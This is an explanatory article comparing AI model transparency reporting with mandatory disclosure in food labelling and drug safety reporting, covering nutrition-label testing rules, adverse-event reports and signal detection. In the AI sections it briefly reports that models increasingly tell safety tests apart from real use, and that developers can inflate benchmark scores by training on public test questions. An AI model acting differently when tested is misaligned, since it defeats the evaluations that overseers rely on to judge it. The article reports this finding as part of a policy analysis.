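# AI model transparency reports compared with mandatory disclosure in food, drugs, finance and telecoms

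## What a disclosure rule consists of

Mandatory disclosure is a legal duty to publish or file specified information, with a penalty for failing to do so. Statutes or regulators require food makers to print nutrition labels, drug companies to report harm that follows the use of their medicines, listed companies to file accounts, and internet providers and large online platforms to publish figures about their services. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) began with voluntary documents, such as the model card, a short statement of a model's intended uses, test results and limits. Outside researchers scored the companies on how much they disclosed. Since 2025 some American states and the European Union have made part of that reporting compulsory. How much the change will achieve depends on details that vary widely between regimes, and the older regimes have a mixed record.

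### Why governments compel disclosure

Disclosure rules tend to appear where one party knows more than the other and the two want different things, as Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman observed in *Disclosure* (2014), their review of the economics and psychology of the subject. A car dealer knows more about a car's safety than the customer does. Similarly, a company's managers know more than its investors, and firms know more than the regulators who oversee them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, conceded in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) that "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs".

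According to an old argument in economics, sellers will disclose without any law. Suppose ten restaurants have hygiene scores from 1 to 10, and each can prove its score at no cost. Diners who see no score assume the average, 5.5, so every restaurant with a 6 or better gains by posting. Diners then know that a restaurant without a posted score has at most a 5, and a 3 on average, so the 4 and the 5 post as well. The process repeats until every restaurant but the worst has posted.

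The argument holds only if diners notice a missing score and infer that it is bad, and many people do neither. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes a laboratory game in which players with private information showed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not. Many of the other players were not suspicious enough when information was withheld, unless they got repeated feedback. Film studios exploit the same habit by releasing weak films without showing them to critics. Loewenstein and colleagues cite research in which such films at first did better than films that critics had seen and panned. Competitors will not always supply the missing information either. A maker of lower-nicotine cigarettes, for example, has little reason to remind smokers of the harm tobacco does.

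Journalists and consumer groups look for some of the missing facts, but unlike governments, they cannot force anyone to disclose them. Governments can also impose common measures, formats and dates, without which nobody can compare one firm's figures with another's, and they can give the demand for disclosure democratic legitimacy. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) treats these powers as the case for public intervention.

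Requiring a statement accomplishes little, though, if no one can verify it. An outsider can test a car's claimed fuel economy, but not whether a doctor sincerely believes that a patient suits a clinical trial. In cases like the doctor's, legislators can at most require the speaker to disclose any conflict of interest.

### The seven questions

Disclosure rules vary widely. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) found several hundred disclosure statutes in just three American states, including rules for dog breeders, pawnshops and art dealers. Any such rule can be described by answering seven questions, each of which can be illustrated with an everyday example.

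1. Whom does the rule bind? Michigan's duty to warn about undercooked food falls on restaurants and other food businesses, not on someone cooking for friends.
2. What must they disclose? A person selling a car in Michigan must give the odometer reading and state whether it reflects the true mileage.
3. To whom? American colleges owe their crime statistics to current and prospective students.
4. When? In Illinois a towing company must give its information before it tows a disabled vehicle, while the owner can still refuse.
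5. Who checks? In Los Angeles County a public health inspector visits each restaurant and scores it on a 100-point checklist.
6. What is the penalty? A taxpayer who knowingly files a false return risks a fine or prison.
7. Who uses the information? Airlines' punctuality records may reach a traveller directly, or through a travel agent who consults them on the traveller's behalf.

### Four routes from disclosure to behaviour

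The last of these questions matters most for whether a rule changes anything, because different users exert different kinds of pressure.

Disclosure may lead buyers to choose differently. The city of San Francisco and the review site Yelp put restaurants' hygiene scores on the pages where people decide where to eat. *Digitizing Disclosure*, by researchers who worked with them, reports that purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants fell 12% relative to the others. An alert for the worst offenders reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that received one were less likely to receive a second.

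Experts and journalists may summarise disclosures that few buyers would read themselves. American environmental groups, for example, have turned factories' reports of toxic releases into rankings that residents can search by postcode. Rules on hazardous chemicals at work seem to have more effect where workers have a union to interpret the technical data.

Regulators may act on the information themselves. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 US financial reform law, the largest financial institutions report to the Federal Reserve, which monitors them for failures that would endanger the whole financial system.

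Courts may punish false disclosures. Eric Orts, a professor of legal studies at the Wharton School, stresses this form of enforcement in *Defending Disclosure*, an essay for The Regulatory Review. When a company lies in its accounts or hides important facts, investors can sue and the government can prosecute. The threat of legal action gives the accounts some value even to people who never read them.

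Firms often act before any of this happens. Fung and colleagues recount that American manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the first figures came out. Presumably managers could guess how neighbours and newspapers would react. Loewenstein and colleagues conclude that disclosure often changes the people who disclose more than the people they inform. The change is not always welcome, because an adviser who has admitted a conflict of interest may feel less obliged to give unbiased advice once the client has been warned.

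### Public disclosure and confidential reports

Only two of the four routes require the public to see anything. A tax return stays between the taxpayer and the state, yet officials act on it and courts punish people who lie on it. The same information can go to officials alone or to the public as well. Inspectors check restaurants all over the United States, and in most places their findings stay in government files. Since 1998, restaurants in Los Angeles County have had to post the result in the window as a letter grade from A to C. Fung, Graham and Weil draw this contrast in *What Makes Transparency Work?* (2009).

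A firm will more readily give a regulator its trade secrets, or details that would help an attacker, if the filing is confidential. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert report prepared for the state's governor, accepts that companies can give sensitive commercial information to government at little risk, provided officials keep it secure. But a confidential filing relies on the regulator alone to have the competence and will to act on it. The same report favours public disclosure wherever possible, because it lets the media, academic researchers and civil society examine the information too.

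A regime can combine public disclosure with private reporting to a regulator. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a list of facts to disclose about AI models that companies use internally. These facts could go into either a public system card (the long safety and testing report that accompanies a major model) or a private periodic report to a regulator.

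### The case for well-designed disclosure

In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) examined eighteen policies and tried to explain why some worked and others didn't. They often found the disclosed information incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it was supposed to help.

Their explanation, which Fung and colleagues had set out in the 2004 paper, is a cycle. A rule compels an organisation to produce new information. Users notice it, weigh it and act on it. The organisation then notices what users did, weighs that, and changes its product or conduct. The cycle can break at any step, and it runs only if the information becomes "embedded" in the routines of both users and the organisation. For users, the facts must matter to something they already want, arrive when and where they decide, and be easy to understand. For the organisation, the users' response must be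 visible and costly enough for managers to care.

The Los Angeles restaurant grades were the model of successful disclosure because diners could see the grade at the door and owners could see when customers stayed away. Disclosure of medical errors failed. In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine estimated that such errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year in hospitals, and several states required hospitals to report them. But telling an error from an unlucky outcome took expert judgement, few people witnessed the errors, and most patients kept choosing hospitals on the advice of their doctors and families, when they had a choice.

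Fung and colleagues also distinguish a rule's effects from its effectiveness. A rule has effects if it changes what people do, but it is effective only if the change serves the rule's purpose. For example, a factory that must report certain chemicals may switch to unlisted ones that are more toxic.

Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found in 2003 that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20% in Los Angeles, compared with the rest of California, after restaurant hygiene grading began. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) extended the hospital records from five years to 26 and found that admissions were already falling from a peak caused by a large salmonella outbreak in Southern California. When they applied the original method to Southern Californian counties that had never changed their grading rules,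 they found the same apparent effect. In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by the decline relative to the whole state but acknowledged that it was insignificant against the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the Los Angeles rule might also have affected neighbouring counties. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the earlier findings that diners' demand shifted and inspection scores rose. Grading may well have changed how diners and restaurants in Los Angeles behaved, but its intended health benefit remains unproven.

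### The case against

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, law professors at Chicago and Michigan, think the search for better disclosure design is a mistake. They open their book *More Than You Wanted to Know* by calling mandated disclosure perhaps "the most common and least successful regulatory technique in American law" (repeated in a post by Ben-Shahar, 2014).

"The Failure of Mandated Disclosure" (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010) argues that most people dislike making complicated decisions, put them off, and settle them on one or two considerations. It contends that a disclosure rule presupposes someone who wants to study the matter and has the literacy and arithmetic to do it. In one study it cites, about one person in a thousand opened the terms of an online contract before agreeing to it, and those who did stayed for a median of 29 seconds on a text averaging more than 2,000 words.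 A software site promised $1,000 in its licence agreement to any user who responded, and the first response came after four months and 3,000 downloads. Cancer patients entering clinical trials often failed to grasp that the treatment was unproven, even though they had every reason to pay attention and received long explanations.

In their view, simplifying the forms does not fix mandatory disclosure, because the underlying choices are complex and disclosures accumulate. After the financial crisis, a federal agency designed an improved mortgage form that did well in tests, but it is only one of at least 50 forms that borrowers receive at a real closing. No single agency controls how many forms they receive, and each disclosure a legislature adds leaves borrowers with less attention for the rest.

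Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue in *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (2015), an essay for The Regulatory Review, that good intermediaries, the experts who read on the public's behalf, replace mandated disclosure and do not need it to do their work. This is their most direct disagreement with Fung's group. A magazine can buy a toaster and test it, but it cannot buy a factory's emissions records or the results of a company's internal experiments, so the claim looks weak for facts of that kind.

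The critique is also narrower than the book's subtitle, *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, suggests. Nearly all its evidence concerns standard information given to laypeople making personal choices. Orts objects that company accounts, banks' reports to the Federal Reserve and tax returns are mandated disclosures too, and few people would abolish them. In *TMI?*, a review of the book, Bubb (2015) adds that some disclosures work without informing anyone. For example, graphic pictures on cigarette packets frighten people, and according to one study they reduced smoking in Canada by 12% to 20%.

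### What evidence would decide between them

Readership figures alone cannot settle the dispute, because the discloser may still have to change if only one reader in a thousand opens the document and that reader is a reporter or a plaintiff's lawyer. Evidence that the discloser responded is not enough either, since a firm can respond by changing only its estimation methods.

Comparisons between similar places with and without a rule would support Fung, Graham and Weil's account if they showed that, under the rule, users' choices shifted, disclosers improved, and the harm that prompted the rule declined. The support would be stronger if the effect grew when officials moved the same information closer to the moment of choice, as the Yelp results suggest it does. The evidence would favor Ben-Shahar and Schneider if such comparisons kept showing no effect even after careful redesign, or if intermediaries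 did equally well where no mandate existed. Studies of this quality are scarce. In 2014 Loewenstein and colleagues knew of no field experiment that followed both sides of a market at once. Bubb therefore recommends testing disclosures one by one, with no presumption for or against them, and the state of the evidence supports that advice.

### Terms for the AI cases

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data and adapted to many uses. The same model may answer questions in a chat window, write software and summarise contracts. EU law uses the term "general-purpose AI model". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review with nominees from more than 30 countries, also uses "general-purpose AI" and defines it by the wide variety of tasks it can perform.

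Training data are the text, images, computer code and other material from which a model learns. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, distinguishes two main stages of training in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, developers reward good responses to teach it to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant. An outsider usually cannot work out from the finished model what it was trained on, and has to rely on the developer's account.

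Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Legislators like it because a developer can count it, and California's law on frontier AI applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. The largest training runs probably passed that mark in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, Inside Privacy's summary of the safety report. But compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, stayed below the threshold.

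An evaluation tests a model's abilities or behaviour, for example by giving it mathematics problems or trying to get its help with a cyberattack. Any laboratory can buy a packaged food and measure its calories again, but nobody outside the company can repeat an evaluation of an unreleased model unless the developer grants access. Even a repeated test may mislead. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a briefing on the safety report by the think tank BISI, lists among the critical findings that models are learning to distinguish safety tests from real use.

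## Nutrition labels on food

People who want AI companies to disclose more information often ask for a "nutrition label", like the Nutrition Facts panel that American law requires on most packaged food. According to the Transparency Policy Project's *Disclosing Nutritional Information to Reduce Chronic Diseases*, before the law shoppers had no way to assess how healthy most of these foods were. Chronic diseases such as heart disease, cancer and diabetes were killing more than 1.5 million Americans a year, and scientists agreed that diet mattered most in preventing them. Supporters of the law hoped that shoppers would eat better and that manufacturers would improve their products.

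### What the label must contain

The U.S. *Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990* requires food labels to give the serving size, the number of servings, the calories and the amounts of listed nutrients such as fat, sodium and protein. Food without this information is "misbranded" and illegal to sell. The Act exempts restaurants and small retailers, but small retailers lose the exemption if they make a nutrition claim.

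To prevent delay, Congress also gave health officials 24 months to issue final rules. If they missed the deadline, their draft rules would become final automatically. For raw fruit, vegetables and fish, Congress tried a voluntary scheme first. Officials wrote guidelines for the 20 most popular kinds of each, and after 30 months they had to report whether enough shops were complying. If too few were, officials had to propose a compulsory rule at once and issue the final version six months later.

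The Code of Federal Regulations' *21 CFR § 101.9* (2022) sets several details that a manufacturer might otherwise choose to its own advantage, including the serving size, which it defines as the amount that people aged four and over customarily eat on one occasion. *21 CFR 101.12 Table 2* (2026) lists reference amounts, which officials took mainly from national surveys of what Americans ate in 1977–78 and 1987–88. If the reference amount for a soft drink is 12 fluid ounces, a 20-ounce bottle holds 167% of it. Any individually sold package holding less than 200% of the reference amount counts as one serving, so the maker cannot halve the calories on the label by calling the bottle two servings.

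The nutrients and their order are also fixed, and a manufacturer may not add others to the box. Officials can change the list without a new statute. The current list includes trans fat and added sugars, though Congress did not name them in 1990, and it omits calories from fat, which was on Congress's list.

Most amounts also appear as a percentage of a Daily Value, a reference amount for one day's diet. The adult Daily Value for sodium is 2,300 mg, so a serving of canned soup containing 460 mg is labeled 20%. Few shoppers would otherwise know whether 460 mg is a lot. Labels include the percentage because Congress instructed that shoppers should be able to understand a figure's "relative significance in the context of a total daily diet".

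The rules even set the type size, which must be at least 22 points for the calorie figure on a standard panel. The eCFR's *Food Labeling* (2026), the government's online edition of the rules, generally requires the panel to be either on the front of the package or immediately to the right of it. Someone comparing two soups will therefore find the same facts in the same order and units, and in much the same place.

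### How officials test a label

Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance lets each company choose how to determine the figures on its nutrition labels. The company may pay for laboratory analysis or calculate them from its recipes, and the FDA tests the results.

The Code of Federal Regulations defines the sample as 12 units from one production lot, one from each of 12 randomly chosen shipping cases. The laboratory combines the units into a composite and analyses it, normally using a method published by AOAC International, a standards association. Because the units are combined, one unusual can will not make a product fail. If eleven cans of the soup contain 500 mg of sodium per serving and the twelfth contains 900 mg, the composite contains about 533 mg per serving.

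Whether that result passes depends on the kind of nutrient.

| Kind of nutrient | Example of a label figure | The label fails if the composite contains |
|---|---|---|
| Added by the manufacturer | 4 micrograms of vitamin D in a fortified cereal | less than 4 micrograms |
| Naturally present | 300 mg of calcium in plain yogurt | less than 240 mg (80% of the figure) |
| To be limited, such as calories, saturated fat or sodium | 460 mg of sodium in canned soup | more than 552 mg (120% of the figure) |

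The soup with 533 mg passes, and one with 600 mg would fail. For natural nutrients and nutrients to limit, officials also allow for the normal error of the laboratory method, so they would not act on a result of 553 mg. The tolerance is fairly generous, since a soup with 552 mg supplies 24% of the Daily Value under a label that says 20%.

The limits apply only to errors that make a food look healthier than it is. A yogurt may contain somewhat more calcium than its label states, and a soup somewhat less sodium. The rules allow no shortfall in added nutrients, presumably because the manufacturer controls how much goes in. If a manufacturer adds more of a nutrient that the food already contains, this stricter rule applies to the total.

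Laboratory tests cannot verify some of the required facts. Table sugar stirred into a fruit yogurt is chemically the same as sugar from the fruit, so tests cannot reliably distinguish the two. In such cases the manufacturer must keep written records, such as recipes or batch records, for at least two years and show them to the FDA on request. If the manufacturer fails to keep them, the food is misbranded, even if the figure on the label is right.

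### Enforcement after sale

Companies print their own figures on Nutrition Facts panels without prior FDA approval, and the government acts afterwards if the figures are wrong. The agency often begins with a warning letter. It can also refuse imports, and the government can ask a court to have misbranded food seized or to forbid its sale. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges, which carry up to a year in prison for a first offence and up to three years if the seller intended to defraud. State and local authorities also enforce the labelling rules, with tiered penalties, according to the George Institute (2024), a health research organisation. Consumers cannot sue under the federal food statute, but many have sued over labels under state consumer-protection laws.

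A system without prior approval can work here because any competitor, newspaper or plaintiff's lawyer can pay a laboratory to check a label.

### What labels changed

*A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors and Industry Practices* (Shangguan, Afshin and colleagues, 2019) pooled 60 intervention studies from 11 countries, covering labels on packages, on menus and at other points of sale. It separated the effects on consumers' diets from those on industry practices, both of which the law's supporters had hoped for. Labelling reduced people's intake of calories by 6.6% and of total fat by 10.6%, and raised their vegetable consumption by 13.5%.

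Manufacturers also changed their recipes, reducing sodium by an average of 8.9% and artificial trans fat by 64.3%. These averages come from only four estimates for sodium and three for trans fat, and the 95% confidence interval for trans fat runs from 37.5% to 91.1%. The researchers found no significant change in the products' calories or saturated fat. Because the analysis combines many kinds of label, its averages are weak evidence of the effect of the Nutrition Facts panel in particular.

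The most striking case is trans fat, which the FDA made manufacturers list from 2006. Vesper and colleagues (2012), at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, compared blood samples from white American adults and found that trans fat levels fell by 58% between 2000 and 2009. The rounding rule probably helped, because trans fat is listed as zero when a serving contains less than half a gram, and a manufacturer could often get to "0 g" by replacing one oil. The rule also means that someone who eats five servings with 0.4 g each takes in 2 g of trans fat from a food labeled "0 g".

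Manufacturers faced other pressures in those years, such as New York City's restriction on trans fat in restaurants, so nobody can say with confidence how much of the decline the label caused. The FDA later banned partially hydrogenated oils, the main source of artificial trans fat, as Mayne (2026), a former official at the agency, recalls in *New Federal Definition of Ultra-processed Foods*. The label may have made the ban easier, because many companies had already changed their recipes by then.

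Ho and colleagues could test the apparent health benefit of Los Angeles's restaurant grades by comparing the county with nearby counties that had not changed their grading. Researchers cannot make this kind of comparison for trans fat labelling because it took effect across the United States at once.

### Labels on the front of the package

Several countries have added a simpler label to the front of the package, where hurried shoppers will see it. *Impact of color-coded and warning nutrition labelling schemes* pooled 134 studies of such labels, many of them randomised trials. Warnings about particular nutrients multiplied the odds that people chose a healthier product by 3.61, and traffic-light colours did so by 1.5. If half of shoppers would choose the healthier product without a label, these figures imply that 78% would choose it with warnings and 60% with traffic lights.

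Less is known about how long such effects last. *The estimated impact of mandatory front-of-pack nutrition labelling policies on adult obesity*, a modelling study for England, used the same pooled analysis to assume that traffic-light labels would cut the energy people buy in packaged food by 6.5%, and warning labels by 12.9%. For lack of evidence, the researchers also assumed that these cuts would stay constant over time. They modelled recipe changes separately. The evidence on recipe changes is geographically narrow. *Front-of-Package Nutrition Labeling and Its Impact on Food Industry Practices* found 39 relevant articles, 21 of them on Australia and New Zealand.

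The United States does not yet require a front-of-package label. The FDA proposed one in January 2025, in *Food Labeling* (2025), for most foods that carry a Nutrition Facts panel. The box would cover saturated fat, sodium and added sugars. According to a law firm's summary, King & Spalding's *FDA Releases Proposed Front-of-Package Nutrition Labeling Rule*, "Low" would mean 5% of the Daily Value or less, "Med" 6% to 19%, and "High" 20% or more. The soup with 460 mg of sodium would be "High". Its maker could reach "Med" by cutting the sodium to 440 mg, or 19%, but few people would taste the change and it would do little for anyone's health.

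In the FDA's experiment, a black-and-white label that included the percentages best helped people identify healthier foods. A senior official said manufacturers might reformulate their products in response. CBS News (2025) reported that companies earning more than $10 million a year would have three years to comply. The FDA (2025) extended the comment period by 60 days, to July 2025, but had still not issued a final rule by 3 December 2026, when Mayne urged it to do so.

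Other proposals are pending. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Cory Booker introduced the Food Labeling Modernization Act in the summer of 2026. It would be the first overhaul of food labels in more than 30 years, according to *Bill would require transparent nutrition information on food labels* (Beach, 2026). On 2 December 2026 the Trump administration published a draft definition of ultra-processed food, with 30 days for comment. Products with certified colours or non-nutritive sweeteners would automatically count as ultra-processed. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said the definition could inform front-of-pack labels, according to *Trump admin releases first federal definition of ultraprocessed foods* (Zimmerman, 2026).

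A label based on that definition would depend on the category "ultra-processed", which experts still dispute, whereas the existing panel lists quantities that a laboratory can measure, such as sodium. Mayne points out that a yogurt thickened with pectin would apparently count as ultra-processed, although the FDA recognises pectin as a fibre and citrus fruit contains it naturally. Mayne also expects a constitutional challenge if the government makes companies print the term, because compelled warnings of this kind are hard to justify under the First Amendment.

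### "Nutrition labels" for AI

Most proposals for AI labels copy the look of the food panel but not its system of measurement. *The Dataset Nutrition Label* (Holland, Hosny and colleagues, 2018) proposes a label for the data on which developers train models. Its modules cover matters such as the data's origin, variables and statistics, and the dataset's publisher can decide which to include. The label prescribes no common unit, test or margin of error.

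Twilio, an American communications software company, introduced "AI Nutrition Facts" labels in 2023 for features of its products. Each label names the underlying model and states, among other things, whether customers' data is used to train it and whether a person is involved in its use. These facts don't need a unit of measurement, and an auditor with access to the company's records could check them. But Twilio chose what the label covers and fills in the answers itself, and no regulator checks them.

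The AI Energy Score, which Hugging Face and partners launched in 2025, comes closer to the food panel because it has a unit and a repeatable method. Testers run a model on a standard type of chip, give it a fixed set of 1,000 inputs for each task, and record the chip's electricity use in watt-hours. However, no law sets a tolerance or penalises a company for a wrong figure. There is also no clear equivalent of a serving, since a short answer and a day of autonomous programming use very different amounts of energy. American internet providers, whose compulsory broadband label also imitates the food panel, have an easier task because prices and speeds come in familiar units.

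Many buyers would rather know how capable or safe a model is. The usual evidence is a benchmark, a set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* (Fourrier et al., Hugging Face, 2023) compared three programs that ran the same multiple-choice benchmark, MMLU, on the same model, Meta's LLaMA 65B. Two programs scored it at about 64% and the third at 48.8%, because they worded the prompts differently and used different methods to decide which answer the model had picked. If a developer printed the highest score, 63.7%, and the law allowed the same 20% shortfall as it does for natural nutrients, the label would fail at any measured score below 51.0%. The same model would therefore pass or fail depending on which program the inspector used.

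A regulator could settle that dispute by prescribing one program, much as officials prescribed serving sizes. For newer systems, it would also have to specify the tools the model may use, the number of attempts and the amount of computation. Even then, a developer could train a model on public test questions and raise its score without making it more useful, while keeping the questions secret would make them harder for outsiders to examine. Models can also increasingly distinguish safety tests from real use, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warned, whereas testing a food does not change its salt content. AI also has no equivalent of the Daily Value. Nutrition scientists can defend 2,300 mg as a reference for sodium, but there is no agreed score above which a model's hacking ability would be too high.

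The rules on added sugar are a better precedent for facts that outsiders cannot measure, such as what data a model was trained on or how much computing power the training used. A law could require developers to keep records of both and show them to inspectors, and could make failing to keep the records a violation in itself.

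## Safety reports and trial results for medicines

Some of a medicine's harms appear only after many people have taken it, whereas a laboratory can check the salt in a can of soup at any time. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 20,000, a trial with 3,000 participants has about a 14% chance of including at least one case. American law therefore requires drug companies to report harm for as long as they hold approval to sell a product. It also requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results, whether or not they are favorable.

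### From the patient to the regulator

Suppose a woman is hospitalized after taking a new blood pressure drug, and her doctor finds that part of her liver has died. This is an adverse event, meaning harm that occurs after someone uses a medicine, whether or not the medicine caused it. The federal rule, eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, also counts overdoses, abuse, withdrawal symptoms and cases where a drug fails to work.

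A doctor who suspects that a medicine has harmed a patient can report the case to the FDA through its MedWatch programme or tell the manufacturer, but for most medicines federal law doesn't require doctors or patients to do either. A company that learns of the case must report it to the FDA, by a deadline that depends on whether the event is both serious and unexpected.

An adverse event is serious if it leads to death, an immediate risk of death, a hospital stay, lasting disability or a birth defect. It may also be serious if the patient needed treatment to prevent one of those outcomes. An event is unexpected if the drug's current label does not list it, even if a pharmacologist could have predicted it. If the label mentions only raised liver enzymes, the death of liver tissue is unexpected because it is more severe.

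The woman's case meets both tests, so the company must send the FDA an alert report within 15 calendar days of first learning of it. If her doctor phones the company on 1 March, the report is due by 16 March. The company must also investigate the case. If it receives a biopsy result on 10 April, it must send a follow-up report by 25 April. If it can learn nothing more, it should keep a record of its attempts. A distributor named on the label has the same duty, but can meet it by passing serious cases within five days to the company that holds the approval.

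The report lists the patient's age, sex and weight, the dose and dates of treatment, the lot number, and any other medicines she was taking, with a code in place of her name. It records whether the problem eased when she stopped the drug and whether it came back if she started again, which can be a strong clue to whether the drug caused it.

Companies put events that are expected or not serious into periodic reports, which they file every quarter for three years after approval and once a year after that. Each report includes an analysis of the period's alert reports and a history of what the company has done in response to adverse events, such as changing the label or starting a study.

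In general, the company must report an event without first deciding whether its drug caused it, and the rule provides that a report is not an admission that the drug did. This removes an obvious excuse for not reporting, but it also means that many reports describe coincidences. The rule is narrower for studies conducted after approval, where the company must send an alert only if it sees a reasonable possibility that the drug caused the event.

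Companies must keep records of adverse events for ten years. If a company fails to keep these records or make the required reports, the FDA may withdraw the drug's approval, and the company can then no longer sell it.

### A public database

For years, reports of adverse events and medication errors went into the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS), which anyone could search through an online dashboard. The FDA receives more than 2 million of these reports a year, according to HealthDay's *FDA Now Providing Daily Updates on Adverse Events* (2025). The public can see how many reports link a drug to liver failure, but the FDA withholds the names of patients, doctors and hospitals.

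The FDA used to release adverse event data quarterly and moved to daily updates in August 2025. On 11 March 2026 it launched a replacement system, the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which publishes reports in real time. AEMS is meant to replace seven databases that together handled about 6 million reports a year on products ranging from vaccines to animal food. The FDA said the old systems cost about $37 million a year and expected to save about $120 million over five years. It also expected fewer freedom-of-information requests, since people would no longer have to ask for reports it had not yet released.

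The launch lets outsiders such as researchers and journalists see the reports sooner. It did not change what companies must submit, as the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) points out. The reports may still be unconfirmed when they appear, and BioSpace's *FDA To Publish Drug-Related Adverse Event Reports Daily* repeats the agency's caution that a report reflects only "the reporter's observations and opinions". A patient may blame a new pill for a heart attack that would have happened anyway, and a doctor and a manufacturer may both report the same case.

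### Finding a signal

Because nobody could reliably spot a new side effect by reading 2 million reports a year, statisticians look for pairs of a drug and an event that appear together more often than expected from the rest of the database. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, developed one simple method using reports from the United Kingdom's Yellow Card scheme. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on the Use of Statistical Signal Detection Methods* (2006), a draft for consultation, explains the calculation with an example in which the event is nausea.

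| | Nausea | All other events | Total reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug | a = 15 | b = 85 | 100 |
| All other drugs | c = 5,000 | d = 95,000 | 100,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio, or PRR, divides the share of the drug's reports that mention nausea by the same share for all other drugs:

PRR = [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)] = (15/100) / (5,000/100,000) = 0.15 / 0.05 = 3

Nausea makes up three times as large a share of this drug's reports as of everyone else's. Chance alone can produce a high ratio when there are few reports, so the guideline also calculates a 95% confidence interval. It first finds s, the standard deviation of the ratio's natural logarithm:

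s = √[1/a + 1/c − 1/(a+b) − 1/(c+d)] ≈ 0.238

Dividing and multiplying the PRR by e^(1.96s), which is about 1.6, gives an interval from 1.9 to 4.8. Under one of the guideline's two tests, a pair deserves a closer look if there are at least three cases and the lower end of the interval is 1 or more. This pair passes easily. If the drug had only 20 reports, including three of nausea, the PRR would still be 3, but the interval would run from 1.06 to 8.5 and the pair would barely pass.

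These cut-offs are conventions, and according to the guideline, no gold standard exists. Higher cut-offs give reviewers fewer false alarms to investigate but cause them to miss more real harms. The guideline therefore calls for someone with medical knowledge to assess each result before anyone treats it as a sign of danger.

### Why the ratio is not a risk

The table contains only reports and does not count the people who took the drug and felt fine, so a PRR of 3 does not mean that the drug triples the risk of nausea. Fifteen reports might come from 10,000 patients or from 10 million. The PRR would be 3 in both cases, but the reported rate would be 1.5 per thousand in the first and 1.5 per million in the second.

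The ratio can also change when the number of people on the drug who have nausea stays the same. If the drug turned out to cause headaches too, and 200 patients reported them, nausea would account for 15 reports out of 300. The PRR would fall to 1 and the signal would disappear. News coverage of a different drug can also lower the PRR. If it prompted 5,000 more people to report nausea after taking that other drug, c would double and the PRR for the first drug would drop to about 1.6, below the cut-off of 2 in the guideline's other test.

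The number of serious adverse drug reactions reported to the FDA grew 2.6-fold between 1998 and 2005, four times faster than outpatient prescriptions, according to *Why are there deadly drugs?*, a commentary on drug safety. Medicines may have become more dangerous, or people may have become more willing to report reactions, and readers cannot tell which from the reports alone.

Careful researchers therefore treat a high ratio as a reason to investigate. *Venous Thromboembolism and Bleeding with Temozolomide-, Bevacizumab-, and Nitrosourea-Based Therapy in Glioma*, a recent study of brain cancer drugs, calculated several such ratios from two databases and described the results as hypotheses, not measures of absolute risk. Estimating a risk requires following a known group of patients, or at least knowing how many prescriptions doctors wrote.

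### How much goes unreported

Most adverse reactions never reach a database. The standard estimate comes from Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir, who reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in 2006. These studies compared official reports with the reactions that researchers found or expected from closer monitoring in hospitals and general practices. The median rate of under-reporting was 94%, so authorities heard of about one reaction in 17.

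Even severe reactions often go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, a later review, cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin detaches. Of 674 cases over six years, only 4% reached the national monitoring programme. In an Australian study of 81 patients with severe skin reactions, 71.6% of cases were reported, and in another, of 80 patients with severe allergic reactions, 47.5% were. Because the rates vary so much, a regulator cannot correct for under-reporting by multiplying every count by 17.

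*An Awareness of Pharmacovigilance Among Healthcare Professionals* (Putri, Ikawati and colleagues, 2023) still describes reporting by health workers as low. A 15-day deadline for manufacturers does not increase this reporting, because the deadline starts only when somebody tells the company about an adverse event.

Companies can also mislead regulators in the reports they do send. *Why are there deadly drugs?* refers to documented incidents in which manufacturers disguised the nature of a reaction. If the doctor also reports the reaction independently, that report can expose the disguise.

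### When reports are enough to act on

Despite these gaps, reports have helped to get dangerous drugs off the market. In August 2001 Bayer withdrew cerivastatin, a cholesterol drug sold in the United States as Baycol. By then the FDA had received reports of 31 American deaths from rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle that can destroy the kidneys. Twelve of the patients had also been taking gemfibrozil, another cholesterol drug, although the label already warned against the combination.

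Doctors knew that all statins could occasionally damage muscle, so the 31 deaths were hard to interpret without a comparison. FDA staff compared reported deaths per prescription and found that the rate for cerivastatin was more than ten times that for any other statin. Under-reporting could explain a gap that large only if doctors had been far more likely to report deaths after cerivastatin than after other statins.

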